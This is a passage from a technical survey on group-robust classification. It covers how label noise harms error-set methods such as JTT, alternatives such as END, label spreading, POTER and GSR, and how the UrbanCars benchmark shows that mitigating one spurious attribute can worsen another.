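As label noise increases, SELF fails sooner than RAD on Waterbirds because it refits on the error set alone. It also keeps the errors with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. RAD keeps the correctly labelled majority at normal weight, so those examples can still outweigh the mislabelled ones if the upweight factor is small.

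Group weighting lost only seven points on Waterbirds and five on CelebA at 30% label noise. It used the same features and equally noisy class labels as RAD and SELF, so most of their collapse must come from selecting examples by error.

The damage was smaller on coloured digits, where RAD still reached 88.8% and SELF 90.6% at 30% noise. On CivilComments, RAD still reached 77.4% at 20% noise but fell to 54.4% with more noise.

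### Why a noise-robust loss in the first model does not help

Losses designed for label noise put less emphasis on examples the model cannot fit, so the model memorizes fewer wrong labels and predicts the true label more often. This does not improve JTT's error set, which consists of the examples where the model's prediction differs from the given label. A model that resists noise differs from the given label on almost every mislabelled example, so almost all of them enter the error set. Stromberg and colleagues make this argument, and it is consistent with the formula for the mislabelled share, which rises toward 100% as ē falls toward zero.

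Oh and colleagues' results for a single model support the same conclusion. They trained it with generalized cross-entropy, a noise-robust loss, and no second stage. At 30% noise on CelebA, the loss raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0%, so it resisted the wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 52.6%, because the loss does not address the shortcut. If that model were the first stage of JTT, it would still misclassify many blond men, but its error set would also contain most of the mislabelled majority-group examples. The first network in *Learning from Failure* uses the same family of losses, and this did not prevent the collapse on CelebA.

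Training the first model until it fits the wrong labels does not fix the error set. Maini and colleagues found that networks learn mislabelled examples late, so by then the model would probably have memorized most of the minority group too, leaving few minority examples in the error set. A fix has to change either the labels or the rule for selecting examples. Oh and colleagues' method, for example, selects examples by the model's uncertainty, and it still reached 81.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with 30% label noise.

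### Noise also harms training with group labels

Mislabelled examples would still be a problem even if the minority were identified perfectly. Jo and colleagues flipped some class labels and trained group DRO with group labels for the training set. AFR refits the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model fits poorly. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
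|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |

Group DRO lost 38 points on Waterbirds and 35 on CelebA at 30% noise. On Waterbirds it fell below the 62.9% that Oh and colleagues measured for plain ERM, though the two experiments used different training settings.

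Part of the reason may be that a group depends on the class label. If the groups come from the observed labels, a landbird on land with the wrong label is put in the group "waterbird on land". At 10% noise, that group would contain about 50 real waterbirds and 350 landbirds. Giving all groups equal weight would then give the mislabelled landbirds on land 87% as much total weight as the correctly labelled ones. The network would therefore be trained on conflicting labels for the largest group in the dataset. Group DRO can make this worse, since it raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, and a group with mostly wrong labels is hard to fit.

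The same calculation shows why equal weights alone do not invert the labels. For any noise rate below 50%, the correctly labelled members of a group have more total weight than the mislabelled ones, though the margin can be tiny. Under JTT, the mislabelled members can have more total weight, because the upweight factor does not depend on the size of the error set.

The effect also seems to depend on which layers the method trains. Group weighting of the last layer lost far less than group DRO, even though both use group labels. One likely reason is that Stromberg and colleagues started from features learned on clean labels, while Jo and colleagues trained the whole network on noisy ones. A linear layer also has much less capacity to memorize wrong labels. The balanced held-out data in Waterbirds makes group weighting look better, but the difference is about as large on CelebA.

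Oh and colleagues also tested SSA, which infers the spurious attribute from a small labelled set and then trains with group DRO. At 30% noise, its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.7% to 74.7% on Waterbirds and from 89.9% to 63.2% on CelebA. This loss is smaller than the one Jo and colleagues found for group DRO itself, so the size of the effect probably depends on the training settings. In both experiments, inferring the groups well did not protect the second stage from the noise.

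Small groups can be more sensitive to label noise even without reweighting. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) randomly flipped training labels in several tabular datasets and one text dataset. They then measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to change calibration significantly for the smallest group, and changed it more than for the largest group. They suggest that a small group has too few correct examples left for the model to learn its pattern.

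On a version of CIFAR-10 with an artificial minority of 30%, the majority's calibration stayed stable until about 25% of the labels were wrong, while the minority's changed even at low noise rates. Methods designed for noisy labels did not remove this difference.

Wrong labels in the validation set would also cause problems, because JTT and most of its successors choose their settings by worst-group validation accuracy. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men and 8,276 non-blond men. With 10% label noise and groups based on the observed labels, the "blond man" group would have about 992 members, of whom 164 would be blond. A perfect classifier would have 17% accuracy on that group. Jo and colleagues assume clean validation labels, and Stromberg and colleagues keep a clean holdout set, so their noise results are probably optimistic for a dataset whose splits were all labelled by the same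 annotators.

### How common wrong labels are

Noise rates of 10% to 30% are high but not unrealistic. Adebayo and colleagues cite an audit of Google Emotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, that found errors in 30% of a random sample of 1,000. They also cite an analysis of MS COCO, a large image dataset, that judged up to 37% of its annotations wrong. Oh and colleagues cite work that estimates that up to 40% of labels in human-annotated image datasets are wrong. These figures are for particularly noisy cases, and a typical dataset may be much cleaner. Even a much cleaner dataset could still be a problem for JTT, because a factor of 100 reaches the inversion threshold at a noise rate of 1%.

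Jo and colleagues note that the Waterbirds benchmark has some mislabelled examples, and that the standard version of CMNIST, a benchmark of coloured digits, has 25% label noise by design. JTT still reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.3% on this version, compared with 3.4% for ERM and 73.1% for group DRO.

In the standard construction of CMNIST, wrong labels are no more common in the error set of an identification model that relies on colour than in the rest of the data. This is probably because the designers flip the labels first and then choose each digit's colour to match the flipped label most of the time, so the model agrees with most of the wrong labels. Waterbirds may be similar. Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the bird's label, so a mislabelled bird usually has the background that matches the wrong label.

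Oh and colleagues added the label noise last, so the background still pointed to the true class, and a model that relied on it disagreed with nearly every flipped label in the majority group. Annotation errors on real photographs are probably closer to this second case when the annotator's mistake has nothing to do with the background. If the background misled the annotator, the wrong label would agree with the shortcut, and the example would stay out of the error set.

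## Selecting examples by something other than error when labels are noisy

JTT collapses under label noise because it selects examples by comparing the first model's prediction with the given label. END instead selects the examples on which the first model is uncertain, whatever their labels. Label spreading corrects the labels before a method such as RAD identifies errors. POTER and GSR use a small group-labelled dataset to weight each training example instead of selecting an error set.

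### Selecting uncertain examples

END (entropy-based debiasing), the method of Oh and colleagues, keeps JTT's two training runs but selects examples by the entropy of the first model's prediction:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Here p_c(x) is the probability that the model gives to class c. With two classes, the entropy is zero when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when it gives each class 50%. The given label does not appear in the formula. If the model gives a landbird on land a 98% probability of being a landbird, its loss is 0.02 with the right label and 3.9 with the wrong one, but its entropy is 0.10 in both cases.

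END has three steps.

1. Train an identification model with a noise-robust loss, a penalty on confident predictions, and weight sampling.
2. Compute the entropy of its prediction for every training example, fit a gamma distribution to these values, and select the examples in the upper tail.
3. Add the selected examples to the training set many more times (100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA) and train a second network on the result with ERM.

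The selected examples keep their given labels, so with 30% noise roughly 30% of those labels are still wrong. Most of the labels that get extra weight are therefore correct, whereas most of the labels in JTT's error set would be wrong.

Oh and colleagues justify the use of entropy with a theorem about a simplified problem. The two classes are equally common, and each input has d features with the value +1 or −1. Feature i equals +1 with probability p_i in one class and p′_i in the other. A fraction η of the labels is wrong. The model is linear and minimizes the expected squared error. An example's score measures how many of its features have the value typical of its true class. If d is large enough, nearly all of the most uncertain examples are among the lowest-scoring in their true class, for any η below one half.

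The noise rate drops out because of the form of the model's coefficients:

$$\beta_i = (1-2\eta)\;k\;\frac{p_i - p'_i}{p_i(1-p_i) + p'_i(1-p'_i)}$$

The constant k does not depend on the noise rate η, so label noise multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, 1 − 2η. At 30% noise, the model's outputs shrink to 40% of their noise-free size. The model becomes less confident about every example, but the ranking of examples by uncertainty stays the same.

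The theorem requires every feature to carry some information about the class, and it does not distinguish core from spurious features. An uncertain example is one with few typical features of any kind, so it could be a minority example or a hard majority example. With many features, the model in the theorem also almost never misclassifies an example, whereas a real network that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land. The entropy of its prediction would then be low, and END would not select the image.

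### What the uncertain model needs

The additions to the identification model address two ways that real networks depart from the theorem. One is that a large network can memorize wrong labels. As it memorizes one, its prediction for the mislabelled example moves from the true class through 50% to the wrong class, so the entropy rises and END selects the example.

To prevent this, Oh and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which for a classifier equals 2 − 2p_y, where p_y is the probability of the given label. If the landbird in the example above is mislabeled, cross-entropy pushes the output toward the wrong label with a strength of 0.98, while the mean absolute error pushes it with a strength of only 0.04.

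A network that barely learns from examples it gets confidently wrong will also barely learn from minority examples that contradict its shortcut, so it can stay overconfident about them. The confidence penalty counteracts this by adding the negative entropy of each prediction to the loss. Weight sampling adds random noise to each training update and saves copies of the network at intervals (every five epochs on Waterbirds). END averages the copies' predictions, so the average is uncertain when the copies disagree about a picture.

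An ablation at 30% label noise measured worst-group accuracy with and without the first two additions. All four versions use weight sampling.

| Identification model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 71.6% | 61.1% |
| Robust loss only | 57.0% | 75.7% |
| Confidence penalty only | 45.9% | 61.8% |
| Both | 81.8% | 77.8% |

Every version does far better than JTT, which had 2.7% and 15.1% in the same setting, so most of the improvement comes from selecting by entropy. On CelebA, nearly all of the further gain comes from the robust loss. On Waterbirds, each addition alone makes the result worse, but combining them improves it. Oh and colleagues attribute the poor result of the robust loss alone to overconfidence. The pattern also suggests that END is sensitive to its settings.

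With both additions, END's accuracy changes little as noise increases:

| Dataset | Accuracy | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Waterbirds | average | 93.4% | 91.4% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| CelebA | worst group | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| CelebA | average | 88.9% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 89.2% |

On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, up to 30% of the selected pictures belonged to the two minority groups. Based on the earlier counts for JTT, about 8% of its error set would be minority pictures at that noise rate.

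Without label noise, END's worst-group accuracy is about the same as JTT's (84.6% and 82.2% in these experiments) and well below SSA's (88.7% and 89.9%). Selecting by entropy ignores the labels even when they are right, which discards useful information. A waterbird that the model confidently classifies as a landbird is a very good candidate for extra weight if its label can be trusted.

END also works when the target is a number, because it can measure uncertainty by the spread of the saved copies' predictions. On the drug-binding dataset Davis, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.79 with END and 0.86 with ERM, but the standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.14 make this weak evidence of a gain. END and JTT need similar amounts of computation, since both train two full networks.

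### Correcting labels by a vote among neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues still select examples by error, but they correct the labels first. They do this on the held-out examples that RAD and SELF use to refit the last layer.

1. Run each example through the trained network and record its features, the inputs to the last layer.
2. Find the example's k nearest neighbours by the distance between features.
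3. Replace its label with the majority label among those neighbours.
4. Run RAD or SELF on the corrected labels.

The vote works well if an example's neighbours all belong to its true class and their labels are wrong independently of each other. At 30% noise, a majority of five neighbours is wrong 16% of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong 8% of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong 3% of the time. More neighbours average out more noise, but they also lie farther away and may belong to another class. An existing bound on the error of nearest-neighbour classifiers suggests a number of neighbours that grows with the noise rate η in proportion to

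$$\left(R^* + \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta}\right)^2$$

where R* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. If R* is close to zero, the suggested number is seven times as large at 20% noise as at 10%, and 36 times as large at 30%. In practice, Stromberg and colleagues searched over 5 to 31 neighbours for Waterbirds and chose larger numbers as the noise increased.

They expect the neighbours to share a class because of neural collapse, a tendency of networks late in training to map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. Ordinary training rewards separating classes but not separating groups within a class, so the groups may not form clusters. They therefore do not recommend spreading spurious-attribute labels in the same way.

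A class does not always form a single cluster. On CMNIST, each class had several, some of them closer to the other class than to the rest of their own. Using too many neighbours or repeating the vote too often made the labels worse, so this dataset needed only three to seven neighbours. On Waterbirds and CelebA, one round of voting corrected most of the wrong labels at 20% noise.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with corrected labels.

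| Dataset | Method after label spreading | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | RAD | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.5% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| CMNIST | RAD | 93.4% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| CMNIST | SELF | 91.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
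| CivilComments | RAD | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | SELF | 60.7% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 61.3% |

Without the vote, RAD fell to 19.5% on Waterbirds and to zero on CelebA at 30% noise. With the vote, RAD does about as well on Waterbirds as weighting the last layer by true group labels. SELF also improves but is less reliable. Its CelebA result at 10% noise has a standard deviation of 23 points across runs, probably because SELF refits on a very small sample of the errors.

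Correcting the labels also helps much more than making the first model robust to label noise. When Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's identification model with a noise-robust loss but did not correct the labels, worst-group accuracy at 20% noise was 46.5% on CelebA and 47.2% on CMNIST.

These results depend on a base network that learned its features from clean labels. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but argue that it can be relaxed, because other researchers have found features to be fairly robust to label noise. Jo and colleagues later reran label spreading with RAD after adding noise to the whole training pipeline. At 30% noise, worst-group accuracy was 68.9% on Waterbirds and 70.2% on CelebA, 18 and 9 points lower than with clean features. Their noise-free results closely match the original ones, so a faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain the drop.

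### Weighting examples by how well they match a reference set

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, weights each training example by how well it matches a reference set of validation examples with known groups. It does not use a first model's errors, and its features come from a network that was not trained on the task's labels. For images, this network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

For Waterbirds, the reference set consists of the 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set. POTER compares training and reference examples with optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest plan for moving one distribution onto another. Within each class, every training example holds an equal share of a pile of sand, and every reference example is a hole that takes an equal share. Moving sand from training example i to reference example j costs the squared distance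 between their features φ, so the cheapest plan solves

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x'_j)\|^2$$

where π_ij is the amount moved from i to j, all the sand has to leave, and every hole has to be exactly full.

Solving this problem also yields a number f_i for each training example, called its dual potential. It measures how much the total cost would rise if example i held slightly more sand. The number is high for an example in a crowded region far from the reference set, such as a typical waterbird on water. It is low for a waterbird on land, which has a short distance to travel. POTER then computes the weights

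$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

The lower an example's potential, the larger its weight. An example whose potential is τ lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, so a small τ concentrates the weight on the best matches and a large τ keeps the weights nearly equal. POTER then rescales the weights so that each class has the same total, caps the largest ones, and trains a single network with ERM.

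POTER only moves sand between examples with the same label. Otherwise, a waterbird on water would lie close to the reference landbirds on water because of the shared background, and would mistakenly receive a large weight. The restriction also helps with wrong labels. POTER compares a landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird" to the reference waterbirds, and in the examples that Jo and colleagues show, its features are far from theirs. This depends on the pretrained features distinguishing the birds, since the backgrounds match.

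Competition among training examples for space in the reference set also matters. When Jo and colleagues replaced the transport step with distance to the nearest reference examples, worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds fell from 90.9% to 76.7%. Plain distance does not account for crowding, because any number of training examples can be close to the same few reference examples.

On clean data, the resulting weights do not balance the groups exactly. Based on average weights multiplied by group sizes, waterbirds on land get 12% of the total weight on Waterbirds, and blond men get 11% on CelebA. Men's share of the weight on blond examples rises from 6% to 24%, compared with 11% under JTT. Weights also vary within groups. For example, a waterbird on water gets more weight if there is some land in the picture.

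### Results under symmetric noise

For the tests with symmetric noise, Jo and colleagues changed the reference set so that each class had equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. The next table compares their method's worst-group accuracy with that of label spreading, which they reran.

| Dataset | Method | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Label spreading and RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
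| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA | Label spreading and RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| CivilComments | Label spreading and RAD | 69.6% | 65.0% | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| CivilComments | POTER | 71.0% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

POTER is clearly better on the two image datasets, though its advantage over END is mostly at low noise rates. On CelebA it leads END by about eight points on clean data. At 30% noise the lead is less than one point, well within the variation between runs. END's figures come from the earlier paper, so the two protocols may differ.

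On CivilComments, the methods hardly differ at 30% noise, and AFR, which collapsed on Waterbirds, reaches 63.3%. Jo and colleagues explain that the main problem in this dataset is the scarcity of toxic comments. AFR and POTER both do much to address this by balancing the classes.

POTER adds little computing time. Once the features are available, the transport step takes 0.07 seconds on Waterbirds and 4.5 seconds on CelebA, and the method needs only one training run. SELF's refitting step takes 5.7 seconds on Waterbirds.

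### Noise confined to minority groups

Symmetric noise affects every group at the same rate. Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups, as could happen if annotators find unusual examples confusing. Even when 60% of the minority labels are wrong, only 3% of the Waterbirds training set (144 images) and 0.5% of the CelebA training set (about 830 images) are mislabeled.

| Dataset | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
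|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Label spreading and RAD | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |
| CelebA | Label spreading and RAD | 79.4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.4% | 73.0% | 63.7% |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.6% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, label spreading falls from 88.1% to 7.5%. It falls most steeply around 50% noise, where a vote among minority examples starts to give the wrong label. If all 11 neighbours of a waterbird on land come from its own group and 60% of them have wrong labels, the vote is wrong about 75% of the time. Spreading then removes many of the remaining correct labels.

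The result also shows that the minority pictures are not simply part of their class's cluster. If they were, most of their neighbours would be correctly labelled majority examples, and the vote would repair nearly every error. The learned features are probably part of the cause. When most waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", a network trained on those labels can fit them best by treating the whole group as landbirds. It then places the group among the landbirds in feature space, so a vote among neighbours confirms the wrong labels.

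POTER avoids both problems because its features do not depend on the task's labels and its reference labels are clean. This noise is also easier for it to handle than symmetric noise. POTER compares a waterbird on land mislabeled as a landbird with the reference landbirds on water. The mislabeled example differs from them in both bird and background, so it should get a small weight. Even at 60% noise, about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep their correct labels, and POTER can give these a large weight.

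### Weighting examples by their effect on a clean target set

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents GSR, which also learns a weight for each example but chooses the weights by their effect on the classifier.

1. Set aside a random 10% of the training data and train a network on the rest with ERM, without group labels.
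2. Keep the features fixed and refit the last layer on the held-out 10%, with equal weights at first.
3. For each held-out example, estimate how a slightly larger weight would change the loss of each group in a small group-labelled target set.
4. Raise the weights of examples that would lower these losses, lower the others, and count groups with a high loss more heavily.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 to 100 rounds, and keep the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set.

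Step 3 uses an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more. For the loss L_g of target group g, it is

$$\frac{dL_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla L_g^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The gradients ∇L_g and ∇ℓ_i describe how the target group's loss and the loss on example i change as the last layer changes. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for that loss's curvature in each direction. If the two gradients point roughly the same way, fitting example i also lowers group g's loss, so the derivative is negative and GSR raises example i's weight. Fitting a mislabelled example usually raises the target set's loss, so its weight falls to zero.

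The formula is exact only if the training problem has a single best solution, which is true when refitting one layer with an ℓ2 penalty but not when training a whole deep network. Restricting the method to the last layer also makes H small enough to compute. For all of ResNet-50, H would take two petabytes of memory, and even the fastest approximation that Qiao and colleagues tried needed 3.6 hours for a single update on Waterbirds. Leaving H out of the formula lowered average worst-group accuracy over four datasets from 82.5% to 79.4%.

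On clean data, GSR and Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining both reached 92.9% on Waterbirds. GSR did better on MultiNLI (78.5% versus 74.7%) and CivilComments (71.7% versus 70.1%), but worse on CelebA (87.0% versus 88.3%). Learning a weight for each example therefore helped mainly on MultiNLI.

To test GSR with label noise, Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out 10% and left the target and validation sets unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero, in effect removing them.

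This test is much easier than the ones for END and POTER. The other 90% of the training data kept its correct labels, so the network learned its features without noise. The target set is also large compared with the noisy data. On Waterbirds, the held-out part has 479 pictures, of which only about 24 should come from the minority groups, while the target set has 600 pictures, including about 300 from those groups. Roughly ten mislabelled minority pictures are too few to judge well how reliably GSR detects them. The experiment does support a practical recommendation by Qiao and colleagues to spend a limited annotation budget first on the quality of the target set.

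### How much clean or group-labelled data each method needs

All four methods use group labels, but for different purposes. The counts in the table are for Waterbirds, whose validation set has 1,199 pictures.

| Method | Group-labelled data | Its use | Where the tests put wrong labels | Additional computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| END | validation set | choosing settings | training set | a second full training run |
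| Label spreading and RAD | clean half of the validation set, about 600 | choosing settings | data for refitting the last layer; in the rerun, also the training set | a neighbour search and two small linear models |
| POTER | validation set, of which 599 pictures form the reference set | computing weights and choosing settings | training set | less than five seconds |
| GSR | validation set in two halves of about 600 | computing weights and choosing settings | held-out 10% of the training set | 5 to 15 minutes |

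POTER can work with a much smaller reference set. Without label noise, it still reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 reference pictures. It reached 89.3% with no group labels, using the entire validation set as the reference and choosing settings by average accuracy. The second result may not hold on other datasets, because Waterbirds' validation set is already balanced between backgrounds. In CelebA's validation set, fewer than 1% of the faces are blond men, and POTER would probably not upweight them much if the reference set had the same mix. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens if a group is missing from the reference set.

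A simpler approach, given a clean, group-labelled set of more than a thousand examples, is to refit the last layer on that set. Noise in the training labels could then do harm only through the features. Jo and colleagues do not include this baseline in their noise experiments, so it is unclear how much of POTER's advantage at 30% noise requires optimal transport and how much comes from having clean group labels. The case for POTER is stronger when the clean set is too small to train a classifier on, as with the 60 reference pictures.

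The assumption of a clean reference set may be unrealistic. Jo and colleagues tested POTER on Waterbirds with some of the reference labels flipped. Worst-group accuracy fell to 87.9% at 10% noise, 85.7% at 20% and 82.5% at 30%. At 30%, about 60% of the reference pictures labeled "waterbird" were really landbirds, because landbirds are much more common there. POTER tolerated this noise impressively well, but the training labels in this experiment had no added noise. If the same annotators label both sets, both will contain errors, and the two experiments do not show how POTER would perform in that case.

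## How reducing reliance on one spurious attribute can increase reliance on another

An error set contains examples that contradict whatever the first model relied on. If the data has a second spurious attribute that the first model used less, the error set may contain few examples that contradict it, and upweighting the set then leaves that attribute correlated with the label. The standard Waterbirds and CelebA tasks can't reveal this problem because each measures only one spurious attribute. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a dataset with two spurious attributes. On this dataset, JTT and several related methods gained accuracy on images where one attribute is misleading and lost accuracy on images where the other is.

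### A dataset with two spurious attributes

Each image in UrbanCars shows a car in the middle of a scene, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background and the object are also each either urban (an alley or a fireplug, for example) or country (a forest road or a cow). Li and colleagues cut the cars and objects out of existing photos and pasted them onto the backgrounds.

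The background matches the car's type in 95% of the 8,000 training images, and so does the object. Given the type of car, the two attributes are independent, which gives these group sizes:

| Background | Object | Share of training set | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| misleads | matches | 4.75% | 380 |
| matches | misleads | 4.75% | 380 |
| misleads | misleads | 0.25% | 20 |

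The validation and test sets contain all the combinations equally often.

Worst-group accuracy would mostly describe the images where both attributes mislead, so Li and colleagues added three other measures. Each is the accuracy on one type of image minus in-distribution accuracy, which is the average over groups weighted by the shares in the table. The background gap uses images where only the background misleads, the object gap uses images where only the object misleads, and the combined gap uses images where both mislead.

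ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower, at 28.4%, when both were.

### What upweighting does to the second attribute

Suppose the first model uses only the background. It then misclassifies the 400 training images with a misleading background, but the object still matches the car in 380 of them. Upweighting these 400 images by a factor of 19 gives them the same total weight as the other 7,600. The shares below are calculated, not measured.

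| Background | Object | Share of weight under ERM | Share after upweighting by 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 47.5% |
| misleads | matches | 4.75% | 47.5% |
| matches | misleads | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| misleads | misleads | 0.25% | 2.5% |

The background now matches the label in half of the training weight, so it no longer helps predict the label. The object still matches in 95%, which makes it the most useful shortcut left. No other upweight factor would change the object's rate, because it is 95% in both the error set and the remaining images.

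This result depends on the two attributes being independent. In the next table, 400 images still have a misleading background and 400 have a misleading object, but the number with both varies.

| Images where both mislead | How often the object matches after upweighting by 19 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% |
| 20 (as in UrbanCars) | 95.0% |
| 200 | 73.7% |
| 400 | 50.0% |

Correcting for the background also weakens the object's correlation with the class if the two attributes tend to mislead on the same images, but slightly strengthens it if they never do. In real photographs, unusual backgrounds probably often come with unusual objects, since a car on a farm track is more likely to have a cow beside it than a fire hydrant. UrbanCars may therefore make the problem look worse than it is in natural data.

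### Why accuracy can fall when a correlation has not changed

The calculation leaves the object exactly as predictive as before, so it doesn't explain why a model should do worse on images where only the object misleads. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, supplies the missing step with a linear model. If the features are independent given the label, logistic regression adds up one contribution from each:

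$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \sum_j \pm\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

Here p is the share of training examples whose core feature points to the right label, and ρ_j is the same share for spurious attribute j. The sign is positive for groups where attribute j points to the right label and negative for groups where it points to the wrong label. The model classifies a group correctly if m is above zero.

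An attribute that matches the label 95% of the time contributes log 19, or 2.94, and one that matches half the time contributes nothing. The table applies this rule to UrbanCars, assuming that the core feature, the car's shape, contributes 2.0, which means it points to the right label for 88% of the training images.

| Group | m with both correlations present | m after removing the background's correlation |
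|---|---|---|
| Both match | 7.89 | 4.94 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.00 | 4.94 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.00 | −0.94 |
| Both mislead | −3.89 | −0.94 |

With both correlations present, the model correctly classifies images with a misleading object because the background cancels the object's influence. When the model stops using the background, the object outweighs the car and the model gets these images wrong. The object gap can therefore widen even though the model relies on the object no more than before.

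In general, removing an attribute's correlation makes the model misclassify a group it previously got right if the attribute matches the label there and m lies between zero and the attribute's contribution. The lowest value of m over all groups always rises, from −3.89 to −0.94 in this example, even though m falls in other groups. If the core feature's contribution is above 2.94, no group becomes misclassified. The car's shape would then outweigh the object, and correcting for the background would be enough.

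Alavi tested this effect on photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds images that matches the label 90% of the time, then editing the images instead of reweighting them. Randomizing the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark is misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background is misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomized backgrounds and to 85.8% with randomized watermarks.

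The losses were larger when a network was trained from scratch on a cat-and-dog task with four artificial attributes. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the experiment randomized an attribute that had been helping while another still misled the network. The network had little else to rely on, since it could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone.

### Methods that infer groups from a first model

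Li and colleagues ran JTT, *Learning from Failure* and EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) on UrbanCars. EIIL splits the training data into two sets so that the relationship between an early ERM model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them, then trains a second model with group DRO on those sets. The last column is calculated from the published gaps, with equal weight on the four combinations of matching and misleading attributes.

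| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Average over the four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 74% |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 | 74% |
| JTT, first model trained for 1 epoch | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 | 81% |
| EIIL, 1 epoch | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 | 77% |
| JTT, 2 epochs | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 | 75% |
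| EIIL, 2 epochs | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 | 76% |

JTT and EIIL reduce the background gap and widen the object gap when the first model is trained for one epoch, but do the opposite when it is trained for two. The attribute the final model handles badly therefore depends on how long the first model is trained.

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues measured how often an ERM model's predictions on the balanced validation set agree with each attribute. After one epoch, 82.6% of predictions matched the background, 60.6% matched the object and about 55% matched the car. After two epochs, the background and the object each matched about 71% of predictions, and the car matched about 63%. The network learns the background first, so an early error set mostly contains images with a misleading background.

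The curves fit the one-epoch result well. This estimate assumes that the background, the object and the car each shift the chance of a given prediction by a fixed amount, and that the model behaves the same on training and validation images. The first model would then misclassify 67% of the training images where only the background is misleading, but only 23% of those where only the object is. With the upweight factor of 100 used in these runs, images whose background matches the label would make up 50% of the training weight, and images whose object matches it would make up 80%. JTT would therefore remove almost all of the background's correlation with the label but leave the object strongly correlated with it.

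The two-epoch result is harder to explain. Li and colleagues say that by then the first model is better at identifying images with a misleading object. But its predictions agree with each attribute about equally often, so its error set should contain similar numbers of images that contradict each. Upweighting may have weakened both correlations by a similar amount, and the final network may then have relied on the background, which is easier to learn.

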